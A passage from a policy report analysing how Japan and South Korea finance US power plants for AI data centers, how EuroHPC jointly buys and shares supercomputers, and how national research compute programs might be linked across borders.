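If the project's expected life is less than twenty years, the expected number of years replaces the 20. The split can therefore switch to 90–10 each year, as soon as Japan has received that year's installment. The Korean text explicitly requires a yearly calculation. The Japanese text does not specify payment dates, but its definitions also apply to each period separately.

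Suppose Japan pays the full $10 billion cost of a gas plant that powers a data center. Assume 6 percent interest, a life of more than twenty years, no US tax and $2.4 billion a year in cash after fuel and other costs. In the first year, Japan is due $600 million in interest and $500 million in principal. Each government gets $1.1 billion, and they split the remaining $200 million 90–10.

| Year | Each government gets before the switch | US gets after the switch | Japan gets after the switch | US total | Japan total |
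|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,100m | $180m | $20m | $1,280m | $1,120m |
| 10 | $830m | $666m | $74m | $1,496m | $904m |
| 20 | $530m | $1,206m | $134m | $1,736m | $664m |
| 21 | $0 | $2,160m | $240m | $2,160m | $240m |

The last row assumes that installments stop once Japan has its principal back, although the memorandum sets no explicit end date for them. Over the first twenty years, Japan would receive $17.8 billion and the United States $30.2 billion. The memorandum requires no cash from the American side, only that the US government try to arrange land, water, energy and customers, and speed up permits.

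That example is optimistic for Japan. Because half of the cash goes to the United States from the first dollar, the plant has to earn $2.2 billion in its first year to pay Japan's $1.1 billion installment. If it earned $1 billion a year instead, Japan would get $500 million a year, less than the first year's interest. The arrears would grow and the switch would never happen. Over twenty years Japan would receive $10 billion, which would return its money without interest. At a 6 percent discount rate, those payments are worth $5.7 billion at the start, a loss of 43 percent.

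The gas plant that Korea is to finance at Encinal, Texas, gives some idea of which case is more likely. It costs about $3.4 million per megawatt. If it ran 90 percent of the time, it would need to earn roughly $96 per megawatt-hour after fuel and other costs to pay a full first-year installment at 6 percent. American industrial customers pay somewhat less than that on average for delivered electricity, even though their price includes fuel. An ordinary power buyer would not agree to such a price, but an AI company in a hurry might, since by the Carnegie estimates a year's delay costs a data center more than doubling its power bill would.

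Korea is better protected than Japan against a bad project. Each of Japan's projects has a separate investment company, so a profitable plant does not make up for a weak one. Korea's projects are all under a single umbrella company, so it can. Take two $10 billion projects on the terms above, one earning $3.2 billion in its first year and the other $1.2 billion. The investor gets $1.8 billion in total under Japan's rules and $2.2 billion under Korea's. *U.S. Investment Projects Avoid ‘Every Man for Himself’ Scenario* (Kim, 2026) reports that the US sought project-by-project sharing in 2026, but the two governments agreed to keep the pool. They still disagreed about exactly how to allocate the money. The US government has also agreed to discuss a fairer split if it becomes clear that Korea will not recover its total within twenty years, which it did not promise Japan.

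### What a refusal costs

Japan and Korea may each decline to fund a project, and the Japanese text leaves that decision to Japan's "sole discretion". A partner that declines loses the interest part of its installment until the United States has collected extra cash equal to the unpaid amount. The penalty appears to apply to projects the partner has already funded. In the example, it would cut the first-year payment to Japan from $1.12 billion to $640 million.

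The president may also raise tariffs, which is probably the bigger threat. Japan sells the United States roughly $150 billion of goods a year, so an increase of ten percentage points would cost Japanese exporters and their American customers up to $15 billion a year between them. A government that has funded only a few projects would lose little from the first penalty but would still face the full tariff increase.

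### Projects that serve AI

Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists two batches of Japanese projects, from February and March 2026. The first included a $33.3 billion gas plant, and the second more gas plants and a group of small nuclear reactors. Enerdata, an energy research firm, gives the gas plants' capacities. Korea announced its first project in September.

| Project | Funder | Committed | Loans signed or money paid |
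|---|---|---|---|
| Gas plant, Portsmouth, Ohio (9.2 GW) | Japan | $33.3 billion | $1.9 billion in loans, April 2026 |
| Gas plant, Pennsylvania (4.3 GW) | Japan | Up to $17 billion | $2.4 billion in loans, August 2026 |
| Gas plant, Anderson County, Texas (5.2 GW) | Japan | Up to $16 billion | $2.2 billion in loans, August 2026 |
| Small reactors, Tennessee and Alabama | Japan | Up to $40 billion | None reported |
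| Two chip factories, Malta, New York | Japan | Up to $21 billion | None reported |
| Gas plant, Encinal, Texas (6.5 GW) | South Korea | $22.3 billion | None reported |

The loans come from the state-owned Japan Bank for International Cooperation (JBIC) and from commercial banks. They equal about a tenth of the $66 billion that Japan has committed to the three gas plants. The loans are signed agreements, so the amount paid out may be lower. JBIC's *Financing for Natural Gas Generation Project in United States* (2026) describes the Ohio loan as the initial investment in a plant that developers will build together with a data center. The link to AI is looser in Pennsylvania and Texas. JBIC's *Financing for Natural Gas Generation Project in Pennsylvania, United States* (2026) and *Financing for Natural Gas Generation Project in Texas, United States* (2026) both list data centers among the expected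 buyers of the electricity, without naming any.

Portsmouth is the most ambitious of these projects. E&E News' *Details emerge about US-Japan deal’s massive gas, nuclear AI projects* reports that the plant is meant to power a 10-gigawatt data center on a former uranium enrichment site. The US government is leasing the land to an affiliate of SB Energy, part of the Japanese technology investor SoftBank Group, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The Department of Energy is Ensuring Affordable Energy Access in Ohio*. SB Energy has also agreed to pay for the new power lines, and W.Media's *U.S. DoE and DoC partner with SoftBank and AEP* (2026) puts their cost at $4.2 billion. The developers planned to break ground in late 2026 and generate the first electricity by 2028.

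Korea's plant at Encinal will take longer, with the first stage due in 2029 and full capacity in 2032, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The developers expect to settle the power contract only in 2027, Lee (2026) reports in *Korea, US unveil 3 investments in energy projects*. The same announcement covered a framework for eight nuclear reactors and a review of an Alaskan gas project, but neither is yet a funded AI project.

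The New York factories belong to GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker. In 2018 it stopped trying to make the most advanced chips, so the factories will support the wider electronics supply more than AI training. According to Associated Press' *GlobalFoundries to open 2 new chip plants in New York* (2026), Japan is to provide the money. President Trump said the US government would receive shares in the company, but the article doesn't mention any for Japan.

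Most of this money buys electricity, which is a necessary but fairly cheap part of a data center. At 1.8 kilowatts per chip, the Ohio plant could power about 5 million Blackwell-class chips, more than the 3 million in Leicht's proposed laboratory. The plant costs about $6,500 for each chip it could power, while Leicht puts the cost of an installed chip at $92,000 or more. Japan is easing a serious electricity bottleneck in the United States, but whoever pays for the chips will decide who uses them.

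### The tariff rulings

On August 29, 2025, six days before Japan signed, a federal appeals court ruled that the president had exceeded his powers under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind his country-by-country tariffs. The Supreme Court struck down the tariffs in February 2026.

Japan and Korea continued with their investment plans anyway. Japan agreed to its second batch of projects a month after the Supreme Court ruling, and it signed all three gas-plant loans after the ruling. According to the Korea Economic Institute's *The $350 Billion MOU Moves Forward After South Korea Passes Investment Act*, Korea's parliament passed its investment act while the US government was investigating Korea and other trading partners under Section 301, a trade law that can lead to new tariffs.

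The ruling still made it harder for the president to enforce the deals. Both memoranda let him punish a refusal with a tariff at any rate he chooses, but he now needs a different law to impose it, and most of the alternatives require an investigation first. The case did not threaten car tariffs, because they rest on a national-security law. Both countries export so many cars that the threat of car tariffs alone may have been enough to keep the deals alive. Both also depend on American troops for their defense, which makes it hard to abandon a promise to Washington even when the legal penalty is weaker.

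### SoftBank, MGX and the Gulf pledges

SoftBank's investments are separate from the Japanese government's pledge, although the two overlap at Portsmouth. In January 2025 SoftBank and MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund, joined OpenAI and the cloud company Oracle as the first shareholders in Stargate, a venture to build AI infrastructure in the United States. They planned to spend $500 billion over four years. SoftBank took charge of finances and OpenAI of operations, and SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, became chairman. According to press reports at the time, SoftBank and OpenAI each held about 40 percent and MGX held a smaller stake.

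SoftBank therefore has a say in how a venture is run, which the Japanese government lacks. It also owned about 11 percent of OpenAI at the end of 2025 and is developing sites itself. *Trump*, a report on the Japanese projects by the radio station Power 107, mentions a former electric-vehicle plant in Ohio that SoftBank bought for Stargate. But a share in the venture does not bring ownership of everything with the Stargate name. At Abilene, the developer Crusoe built the data center, and Oracle rents it to serve OpenAI. SoftBank's companies pay to use OpenAI's models. Neither SoftBank nor MGX has announced any right to computing time or model weights as part of its stake.

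The Gulf governments have made even larger promises. In March 2025 the United Arab Emirates pledged $1.4 trillion over ten years, and Saudi Arabia pledged $600 billion in May and raised it to almost $1 trillion in November. These totals cover many industries, so they should not count as AI funding. Meeting the Emirati pledge would take about a quarter of the country's economic output each year, so much of the money may never arrive.

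The Emirates made a more specific promise. When the US and Emirati governments announced the Abu Dhabi campus in May 2025, the White House said the Emirates would also build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates. As part of the same deal, the US government allows exports of advanced chips to Abu Dhabi, so the Emirates do get compute for their money. Japan and Korea had less reason to ask for this, since they could already buy American chips without such a deal. They could have asked for computing time at the sites they help to power, but neither country's memorandum provides computing time or access to models.

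### Whether the deals are worth it

Tariff relief is the strongest argument for Japan and Korea to invest. At a 6 percent discount rate, saving $15 billion a year in tariffs forever would be worth $250 billion to Japan. If the whole $550 billion went into projects as weak as the $1 billion-a-year plant, Japan would lose about $235 billion, which would nearly cancel out that benefit. Better projects would leave Japan ahead. The $250 billion estimate is generous, though, because American buyers would have paid part of the tariff and a later president could raise it again.

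Supplier contracts could add to the return. Lutnick expected Japanese companies to provide gas turbines, transformers and cooling systems for the new power supply, according to S&P Global. The memoranda give the partner's firms preference over other foreign suppliers but not over American ones, and JBIC describes Japanese firms as having "expressed interest" in the gas plants. Korea got a somewhat firmer offer at Encinal, where the US government also intends to let Korean companies supply turbines for similar projects. Chou, of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, sees the Japanese memorandum as a powerful framework that advances both countries' industrial and security interests. That is plausible for turbines and transformers, but Japan's benefit from AI itself is indirect. More American capacity may make AI services cheaper or more plentiful for Japanese customers, who would get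 them on the same terms as anyone else.

The partners' weak control is harder to defend. The US government manages the investment companies, and under both memoranda neither side owes the other a fiduciary duty, the legal obligation to look after an investor's interests. If American officials chose a plant for political reasons and it lost money, Japan could complain through the consultation committee but would be unlikely to receive compensation.

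Jiji Press' *JBIC, 2 American Banks to Lend 4.6 B. Dollars for U.S. Projects* (2026) reports that Japan's finance ministry turned to foreign banks because Japan's U.S. investments need so many dollars. Citibank and JPMorgan Chase are providing two-thirds of the loans for the projects in Pennsylvania and Texas, and a Japanese state insurer covers their share. This eases pressure on the yen, but American banks earn interest on most of the money while the Japanese state bears the risk that the plants fail.

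Whether the deals take capital away from AI projects at home depends on where the money would otherwise go. JBIC added 21.5 trillion yen of lending capacity, around $140 billion, to its budgets for the investments in the United States, and the government put in 320 billion yen of new capital to support it (JBIC, 2026). At Leicht's prices, the $66 billion committed to the three gas plants would buy at least 660,000 installed chips, more than the EU plans for all five of its gigafactories. Japan could not simply redirect the full amount to a public research cluster, because lenders expect repayment from a plant with paying customers, while a cluster might earn nothing. The 320 billion yen, about $2 billion, is a better measure of the public money that Japan could have spent at home, though the cost will be higher if the plants do not repay their loans.

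## How European states buy and share supercomputers together

Thirty-nine states buy supercomputers together through EuroHPC, which gives its funders computing time in proportion to what they pay. Japan and South Korea, by contrast, are paying for American power plants without any claim on the computers those plants will power. EuroHPC's arrangement works well for scientific machines such as JUPITER in Germany, one of the ten fastest supercomputers in the world, but it has not yet built anything on the scale that frontier AI developers use. In July 2026 the EU opened bidding for up to seven much larger sites, but it had not secured most of the money.

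### A joint buyer with its own budget

EuroHPC is a "joint undertaking", a body the EU creates by regulation to run a program with outside partners. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021) sets out its basic rules. EuroHPC has its own legal personality, so it can own machines, sign contracts and go to court. Its seat is in Luxembourg. Its mandate ends in 2033, but it must launch its last tenders by the end of 2027, or 2028 in exceptional cases.

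The EU first promised EuroHPC up to €3.08 billion for the 2021–2027 budget period. In January 2026, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) raised this to €4.12 billion. Member states together must at least match the EU's money, which would bring the total to about €8.2 billion. The biggest American technology companies spend more than that on compute in a week, and EuroHPC's budget also has to cover research grants and training.

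The states pay their half separately, with each government mostly funding the machine on its own territory. It can count the running costs as an in-kind contribution once an auditor has certified them. Governments without a machine can contribute by co-funding their own researchers in joint projects. Each state can also veto the use of its money for applicants from its own country.

### Hosts, owners and users

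EuroHPC starts a purchase by inviting computing centers to bid to host a machine. A center applies with the backing of its government, or of several governments that form a "hosting consortium". The site must be in an EU member state. EuroHPC compares the bids on lifetime cost, the center's experience, and the quality of the building and its network connections. The government must commit in writing to pay the costs the EU will not cover. A country that already hosts a large machine must wait five years before it competes for the next generation. This rule spreads the machines across countries but may exclude the most experienced center.

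After choosing a host, EuroHPC signs a hosting agreement and then runs a tender for the hardware. The host operates the machine and reports each year on who used it. The EU's share of the cost determines its share of the computing time.

| Type of system | The EU pays up to | Who pays the rest | Owner | EU's share of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest supercomputers | 50% of purchase and running costs | Host country or consortium | EuroHPC | Up to 50% |
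| Mid-range supercomputers | 35% of purchase and running costs | Host country or consortium | EuroHPC and the host side | Up to 35% |
| Industrial supercomputers | 35% of purchase cost | Private partners | EuroHPC, alone or with the partners | Up to 35% |
| AI gigafactories | 17% of the cost of the computing infrastructure | Member states match the EU; a private consortium pays the remainder | EuroHPC owns the part it paid for | Up to 17% |

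The host country gets the rest of a supercomputer's time or, if a consortium hosts the machine, the members divide that time among themselves. Anyone in an eligible country can apply for the EU's share, and expert reviewers rank the applications. Time is free for public-sector researchers, EU-funded research and, generally, small companies developing something new. All users except small companies have to share their results openly.

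Companies can also buy time at market prices, but only up to 20 percent of the EU's share. On one of the largest machines, that is at most a tenth of the machine's total time. The EU can demand direct access for emergencies, security and defense. Under the 2021 rules, EuroHPC was to focus on civilian uses, but the 2026 amendment removed that wording.

### Who votes on what

The European Commission holds half of the votes on the governing board and must cast them as a block, so no decision can pass without its support. The states hold the other half, and how they divide it depends on the decision.

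| Decision | How the states divide their half | Majority needed |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting members, appointing the director, rules for the EU's time on supercomputers | Equally among all members | The Commission and half of the states |
| Plans for new machines, choice of host | EU members only | The Commission and 55% of EU members, with 65% of their population |
| Tenders, choice of supplier and disposal of a machine | In proportion to what each state paid for that machine | 75% of all votes |
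| Research, skills and networks | Equally in a first vote, EU members only in a second | The Commission and 55% of the states, then the same majority as for choosing a host |

Because there are 39 members, each state has only about 1.3 percent of the vote on general matters. States that pay for a machine have much more power over it, because votes on individual machines are weighted by contribution. The Commission holds 50 percent of these votes and decisions need 75 percent, so it also needs half of the states' votes. A country that pays more than half of the states' share can therefore block the choice of a supplier or a sale.

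### JUPITER from decision to users

EuroHPC chose the Jülich research center in western Germany to host JUPITER in June 2022. In October 2023, it signed a €273 million contract for the main hardware with the French company Eviden and the German company ParTec. Chancellor Friedrich Merz opened the machine in September 2025. The project has a budget of about €500 million, including several years of operation. EuroHPC pays half, and the German federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia pay a quarter each.

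JUPITER has about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, each of which combines an AI chip with a conventional processor. Its budget was roughly €21,000 per chip, far below Leicht's estimate of at least $92,000. Part of the difference is that Jülich ordered an older generation of chip and put it in prefabricated modules. The low price also suggests that a public buyer with an experienced computing center can pay less than Leicht assumes, at least for a machine of this size.

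Researchers across the member states compete for the EU's half of the time through EuroHPC's calls. Germany allocates the other half, largely through the Gauss Centre for Supercomputing, an alliance of its three national computing centers. The EU's half is equivalent to 12,000 chips running all the time, or about 300 chips per country if it were divided equally among users in all 39 member states. EuroHPC sets no such quotas, but its board monitors how much time each country gets and can adjust the allocation between types of user.

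JUPITER is large enough for serious AI research but small for frontier training. A GH200 chip can do about 10^15 calculations a second at the precision commonly used for training, and big training runs might achieve 40 percent of that. At this rate, the whole machine would take about four months to do the 10^26 calculations in a recent frontier model's final training run. The EU's half would take about eight months, with no time left for experiments or other users.

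### From AI factories to gigafactories

EuroHPC built its first machines mainly for scientific simulations, such as climate and materials models. In December 2024 it began selecting "AI factories", supercomputing centers with AI-oriented hardware and staff who help companies use it. The EU and seven member states committed €1.5 billion to build or expand the supercomputers for the first group, according to The Logic, a Canadian business news site. EuroHPC now has 19 AI factories, including one at Jülich. Some are expanding existing machines, such as Italy's Leonardo supercomputer, whose upgrade first appeared in the November 2026 ranking of the world's 500 fastest systems.

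The Council of the European Union expects the most advanced AI factories to develop "mainly middle-range AI models". It estimates that the next generation of frontier models will need at least three to four times as many chips as the best of these factories have. The Commission announced a plan for gigafactories of that size in April 2025, and the January 2026 amendment authorized EuroHPC to support them.

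A gigafactory is closer to a commercial data center than to JUPITER. A consortium of companies, possibly with public partners, builds and runs it. The EU pays up to 17 percent of the cost of the computing infrastructure, or promises to buy computing time of the same value. One or more member states have to put in at least as much as the EU. If the EU pays its maximum and the states only match it, together they get 34 percent of the computing time, equivalent to about 34,000 chips at a site with 100,000.

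These terms are generous to public users because the consortium pays all the running costs. At a site with €4 billion of computing equipment and €1 billion of running costs over five years, for example, the EU and the host country would each pay €680 million and together get 34 percent of the time. The private partners would pay €3.64 billion for the other 66 percent, or almost 40 percent more per hour than the public side. They would have to recover that from customers who could rent from Amazon or Microsoft instead.

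The public funders also get some control over who uses the site. The company that leads the consortium must have its headquarters in the EU and owners based there. A public board can block changes of ownership, moves of critical equipment outside the EU, and access deals with foreign organizations that raise security concerns. This is much more control than Norway or Britain obtained from the hosting deals with OpenAI and Microsoft, though neither country was offering to pay a third of the cost of the computers.

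### The July 2026 call

The European Commission opened bidding for seven AI gigafactories on July 30, 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* that the EU and member states would contribute about €10 billion and private investors another €20 billion. Each site would have at least 100,000 advanced chips. French companies had already announced a bid, called AION.

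According to Stan, only about €1 billion of the money was committed. That figure may leave out some national promises, because a government that wants a site has to commit its share before the call opens. Even so, the EU has a large funding gap to fill. Seventeen percent of €30 billion is about €5 billion, more than the EU's total contribution to EuroHPC for 2021 to 2027. The amendment allows the EU to add money from other programs if the other members match it, but does not guarantee that the EU will do so.

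The total also looks low for seven sites. €30 billion for 700,000 chips is about €43,000 per chip, including the buildings and power systems. At Leicht's price, the money would pay for only three or four sites. JUPITER shows that his price may be too high for a skilled public buyer, but the gigafactories need newer chips and far more electricity. More likely, EuroHPC will support fewer sites or the sites will open in stages.

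The EU wants the gigafactories to be running by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026). That is about 23 months after the call opened, and choosing the winners will take up part of that time. Carnegie's figure for building in Germany was 42 months, even for a smaller site that already had its main permits. A bidder with a prepared site could come close to the mid-2028 date, but a new German project almost certainly could not.

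If EuroHPC did get all seven gigafactories built, Stan reports that they would more than double the EU's AI compute. The EU's 17 percent share would equal 119,000 chips, ten times as many as in its half of JUPITER, and the chips would be faster. EuroHPC can give time on these chips free to European teams that develop open frontier models and win an EU-wide competition. With Blackwell-class chips, the EU's share of a single gigafactory could complete a training run of 10^26 calculations in about 11 weeks. But frontier runs will probably be much larger by 2028, and the competition would have to favor a few big projects over hundreds of small ones.

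### Canada and the other members outside the EU

Canada became the 39th member on October 30, 2026, at a summit in Montréal (EuroHPC JU, *Canada Becomes the 39th Participating State of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking*, 2026). All 27 EU countries belong, so 12 members are now outside the EU. In their *Joint Statement* (2026) from the summit, Canada and the European Union also promised to work together on "trusted and sovereign cloud and compute infrastructure".

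Canadian researchers and start-ups gain access to JUPITER and the other EU-funded supercomputers, according to *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs* (Loupia, 2026). They have to compete with other users for time, and Canada gets no fixed share. Some of this access is not new, judging by the wording of the 2021 regulation. Users in any country associated with Horizon Europe, the EU's main research program, already qualified for the EU's share of time on machines bought after 2020, and Canada has been associated since 2024. For older machines such as Leonardo, the regulation required association with the previous program, Horizon 2020, which Canada never joined, so Canada's membership may make more difference there.

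The regulation sets no membership fee. A new member has to contribute something, but it decides how much and can count money it spends on its own researchers in joint projects. Canada can therefore join at a modest cost. It can leave on six months' notice, although it would still owe anything it had already committed.

Canada can vote on some EuroHPC decisions, but not on those that matter most for new capacity. It has 1.3 percent of the vote, the same as Germany, when the board appoints a director or sets the rules for the EU's time on supercomputers. It has no say in which machines EuroHPC plans to buy or where they go, and it cannot host one. Canada has less say over gigafactories, where only EU members and the Commission set the rules for the EU's time. Canadian companies can, in principle, join a gigafactory consortium, but they cannot lead one unless their owners are in the EU.

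Britain joined in 2024 on similar terms. Like Canada, it is associated with Horizon Europe and can neither host a machine nor vote on where one goes. The main difference is in research grants, because labs and companies from a non-EU member can win them only from EU programs with which their country is associated. Britain takes part in nearly all of Horizon Europe. Canada's association covers only Pillar II, which funds joint research on industrial and social problems, according to the Government of Canada's *Joint Statement of the first meeting of the Canada-European Union Digital Partnership* (2025).

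Norway, Switzerland and Iceland have got more out of EuroHPC by helping to pay for LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland. As members of its consortium, they are guaranteed a share of the national half of its computing time. Canada could make a similar deal, because a host can invite new members to join its consortium if the Commission agrees. A guaranteed share would suit a government that needs compute every year, while a right to apply may be enough for occasional large research projects.

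The EU may want something in return from Canada. The 2021 regulation envisages international access "mainly based on reciprocity", and Canada is planning a public AI supercomputer under a C$890 million program. AI minister Evan Solomon has indicated Canada would be open to linking it to the European network, according to McLauchlan (2026), in *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*. But in December 2025, while Canada was still considering the EU's offer, Solomon said Canadian research and development would come first, according to Osman (2025), in *Canada's supercomputer is for Canadian research and development first, says AI minister*. Giving European users a small share of the machine's time would be compatible with both statements.

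### Speed, scale and independence

EuroHPC is slow by the standards of AI companies. The 2021 regulation aimed for exascale computing, a billion billion calculations per second, between 2022 and 2024, but JUPITER reached that level in November 2025. EuroHPC chose France to host its second exascale machine, Alice Recoque, in June 2023 and now expects it in 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's press release *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). Several generations of AI chips come out in those four years. The same press release puts JUPITER fifth in the world.

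Some of the delay comes from rules that make sharing possible. EuroHPC must choose a host before it orders hardware, and it can choose a host only after a government has promised to pay. Public tenders take longer than buying directly from Nvidia, but they let 39 states check how EuroHPC spends their money. The delay is easier to justify for a scientific instrument, which stays useful for years, than for a cluster meant to train a frontier model, which can be outdated before it opens.

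Solomon says that joining gives Canada "access to a compute power no one can build alone". That is not quite true of JUPITER, since Canada's own supercomputer program is worth about €550 million, slightly more than JUPITER's entire budget. At this scale, pooling offers a wider variety of machines and cheap access to spare capacity. A Canadian lab can use a machine in Germany without its government buying another one. Solomon's argument is more convincing for gigafactories, where the publicly funded third of the cost could alone be well over €1 billion per site.

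Even with pooling, EuroHPC operates at a far smaller scale than American companies. Loupia points out that Europe and Canada together do not match the huge data centers in the United States. The seven gigafactories combined would have fewer chips than Meta's planned 1.7-gigawatt site could power. Supporters could reply that most European scientists and start-ups do not need to train a frontier model, and that a few thousand chips for a month can be enough for a specialized one. JUPITER and the AI factories suit those users well but are a poor fit for a single team that needs most of a machine for a year, which is one reason for proposals for a separate European "CERN for AI".

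Supporters also defend the larger sites as a step toward independence. In a statement carried by the business group EACCNY, Nicodemos Damianou, a Cypriot deputy minister, called investment in AI infrastructure essential for Europe's "resilience, competitiveness, and sovereignty". The European Commission's *EuroHPC Regulation amended to strengthen Europe's AI and quantum capabilities* (2026) presents the amendment as supporting Europe's "strategic autonomy". All national delegations voted for the amendment, according to the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2026).

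Europe controls the finished machines but depends on American chips. A public body owns JUPITER, a German center runs it, and EU law determines how the partners divide its time, so an American tenant cannot take over the capacity the way Microsoft did at Narvik. JUPITER runs on Nvidia chips. A smaller part of its design uses a processor from the French company SiPearl, but that processor does not replace the AI chips. Alice Recoque will use chips from AMD, another American company, and Stan expects the gigafactories to depend on American chips too.

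The 2026 amendment reflects this compromise by directing EuroHPC to use a European supply chain "as far as possible" while still getting the best components. It also allows EuroHPC to negotiate framework contracts that every gigafactory can use to buy AI chips. A single order for several hundred thousand chips could bring better prices and earlier delivery than seven separate orders, but it would probably go to the same American suppliers.

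## Linking national research computers across borders

The United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea each have or plan a public program that gives researchers AI compute. The American and British programs require projects to be based in their own country, so a team in an allied country usually cannot apply. EuroHPC shows that states can open their machines to each other's researchers fairly cheaply. Training one model on several countries' machines is much harder, and today's public machines are too small and too busy to produce a frontier model even if combined.

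### Five national programs

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) mostly lends time on machines that American universities and laboratories already run. The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched it as a pilot in 2024, and it served about 900 teams in its first two and a half years (Bruch 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations*). Its machines are small by industry standards. A January 2026 guide for applicants listed five with H100-class chips, about 1,360 chips in all (Dahan, Michael and colleagues 2026, *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*). Companies also donate cloud time, but Amazon, Google and Nvidia had paused their cloud offers by that month.

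Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) has one large machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, with 5,448 of the same Nvidia chips as JUPITER. A smaller AMD-based machine in Cambridge, Zenith, has replaced an older one. The British science ministry (DSIT) plans a £750 million system that would draw up to 10 megawatts in early 2028 and 20 to 30 megawatts about two years later, according to its *Expression of Interest* (2026). Thirty megawatts would power about 17,000 Blackwell-class chips.

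Canada's public AI supercomputer does not exist yet. McLauchlan reports that the government expects to choose a builder early in 2027. The *Program guide* from ISED, Canada's industry ministry, sets a target of significant service within 18 months of the funding agreement, so researchers are unlikely to get much use from the machine before the second half of 2028. At Leicht's price per installed chip, the budget would buy around 6,500 chips.

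Canada is putting more money into commercial compute. Its fund to help companies pay for compute has grown to C$1 billion and now favors Canadian-owned clouds (Potter, 2026, *Ottawa's AI compute fund now favours Canadian-owned clouds*). The government has also promised loan guarantees and purchase commitments to help Canadian AI companies get access to 500 megawatts (Scott, 2026, *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government's 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge*). That would be enough power for about 280,000 chips, over forty times as many as the public machine might have.

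*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) reports that Japan's main public AI machine, ABCI 3.0, has 6,128 Nvidia H200 chips. It also describes a Korean plan for more than 260,000 chips, but most of those are for companies such as Samsung and Hyundai. The Korean government's first purchase, in 2025, was about 13,000 chips, which commercial cloud companies run.

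| Program | Size now | Budget | Who may apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: NAIRR | About 1,360 H100-class chips, plus older chips and donated cloud time | $35 million over five years for the operations center; the machines have separate funding | Researchers, teachers and some small companies, all working through an organization in the US |
| UK: AIRR | 5,448 chips at Bristol, plus Zenith | About £350 million by 2030 for Bristol and Cambridge; £750 million for the next system | UK researchers, public bodies and companies, for projects carried out in the UK |
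| Canada: Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program | None yet | Up to C$890 million over seven years | Canadian researchers and industrial research teams |
| Japan: ABCI 3.0 | 6,128 chips | Part of an economy-ministry program of about $1 billion | Companies, universities and research institutes, for a fee |
| South Korea: state-funded chips | About 13,000 chips | About 1.46 trillion won in 2025 | Korean companies, universities and research institutes |

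### An application from Toronto

To link their national research computers, countries need a common login, a review process they all accept, a rate for exchanging chip-hours, and rules on data and security. For example, a university team in Toronto might want 200,000 chip-hours, equivalent to 1,000 chips running for a little over eight days, to train a model that finds tumors in medical scans.

The Canadian team must first find a program that will accept it. It cannot use NAIRR, because every user must work through an organization physically based in the United States. ACCESS, the NSF program that allocates time on many of the same machines, normally requires a US-based project leader. *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, the official British guidance, requires all projects to take place in the UK and aim to benefit it. In either country, the Canadians would need a local partner to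 lead the project. But Canada joined EuroHPC in October 2026, so the team can apply for time on JUPITER in its own right.

Countries review applications for computing time very differently. NAIRR sends short proposals to at least two reviewers each month, and a committee from the computing centers then matches the successful ones to machines. In Britain's latest call for Isambard-AI, described in *AI open access call* (2026), applicants had to review up to five rival proposals, and officials could use a lottery to choose among the strongest. Two countries can keep different systems if each trusts the other's decisions. Otherwise, they have to set up a common review. EuroHPC centrally reviews applications for its share of computing time. In November 2026, its board approved the choice of a supplier for a new peer-review platform, according to *Documents*, EuroHPC JU's list of official decisions.

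Without a shared login, researchers have to register separately at each computing center they use. EuroHPC commissioned its Federation Platform to provide a single sign-on and one place to manage projects, software and data across its machines. A group led by CSC, the Finnish center that runs LUMI, won the contract. When a researcher logs in, the platform sends them to their own university's login page, the university confirms who they are, and the platform passes that confirmation to the supercomputer. Canadian universities already belong to a national login network that connects to the European one, so giving their researchers access to the shared login should be fairly easy.

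The login proves who someone is, but the computing center still decides whether to admit them. It may check a user's nationality, employer and project against sanctions and export-control rules. NAIRR requires US citizenship for a few of its machines, and British applicants have to answer questions about research security. A German center could save time by accepting a check that Canada has already made, but it would probably want to keep the right to refuse access.

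Patient scans raise a separate problem because the hospital that holds them must agree to send them abroad, and EU data-protection law also applies once they are in Germany. The transfer is easy, since a 100-terabyte collection takes about a day over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. A cautious hospital may care more about the route, because roughly 80 percent of Canada's internet traffic passes through the United States. Canada and the EU have agreed to take the first steps toward a direct transatlantic cable.

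Canada may eventually have to offer something in return. Countries can exchange hours, but they need a conversion rate because chips vary so much. If Canada offered 5 percent of the time on a 6,500-chip machine, it would contribute about 2.8 million chip-hours a year. If those chips were twice as fast as JUPITER's, a fair exchange would be 5.7 million chip-hours on JUPITER, or just under 3 percent of its time, enough for 28 projects like the Toronto team's.

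Canada's rules would allow it to exchange computing time with Europe, but ISED requires Canadian institutions to decide who can use the machine and for what. A Canadian committee could reserve hours for Europeans, but giving the decision to a joint board would be harder to reconcile with that requirement. Britain has also kept the power to decide who uses its next system. Because Britain belongs to EuroHPC, its researchers can apply for time on JUPITER, while a German team has no equivalent right to use Isambard-AI.

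### Why training one model across sites is harder

Each project in a federation normally runs on one machine, so the connections between countries only have to carry files and logins. When one model is trained across several sites, the connections also have to carry the results that the chips keep exchanging.

In ordinary training, each group of chips works on a different batch of text and calculates how the model's weights should change. The groups then average their changes, update the weights and start the next step. For a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes per weight, each site must send about 200 gigabytes at every step. That takes at least 16 seconds over a 100-gigabit line. If the calculation takes 10 seconds, the chips are idle more than 60 percent of the time. Inside a cluster this isn't a problem, because each chip has its own connection of several hundred gigabits per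 second.

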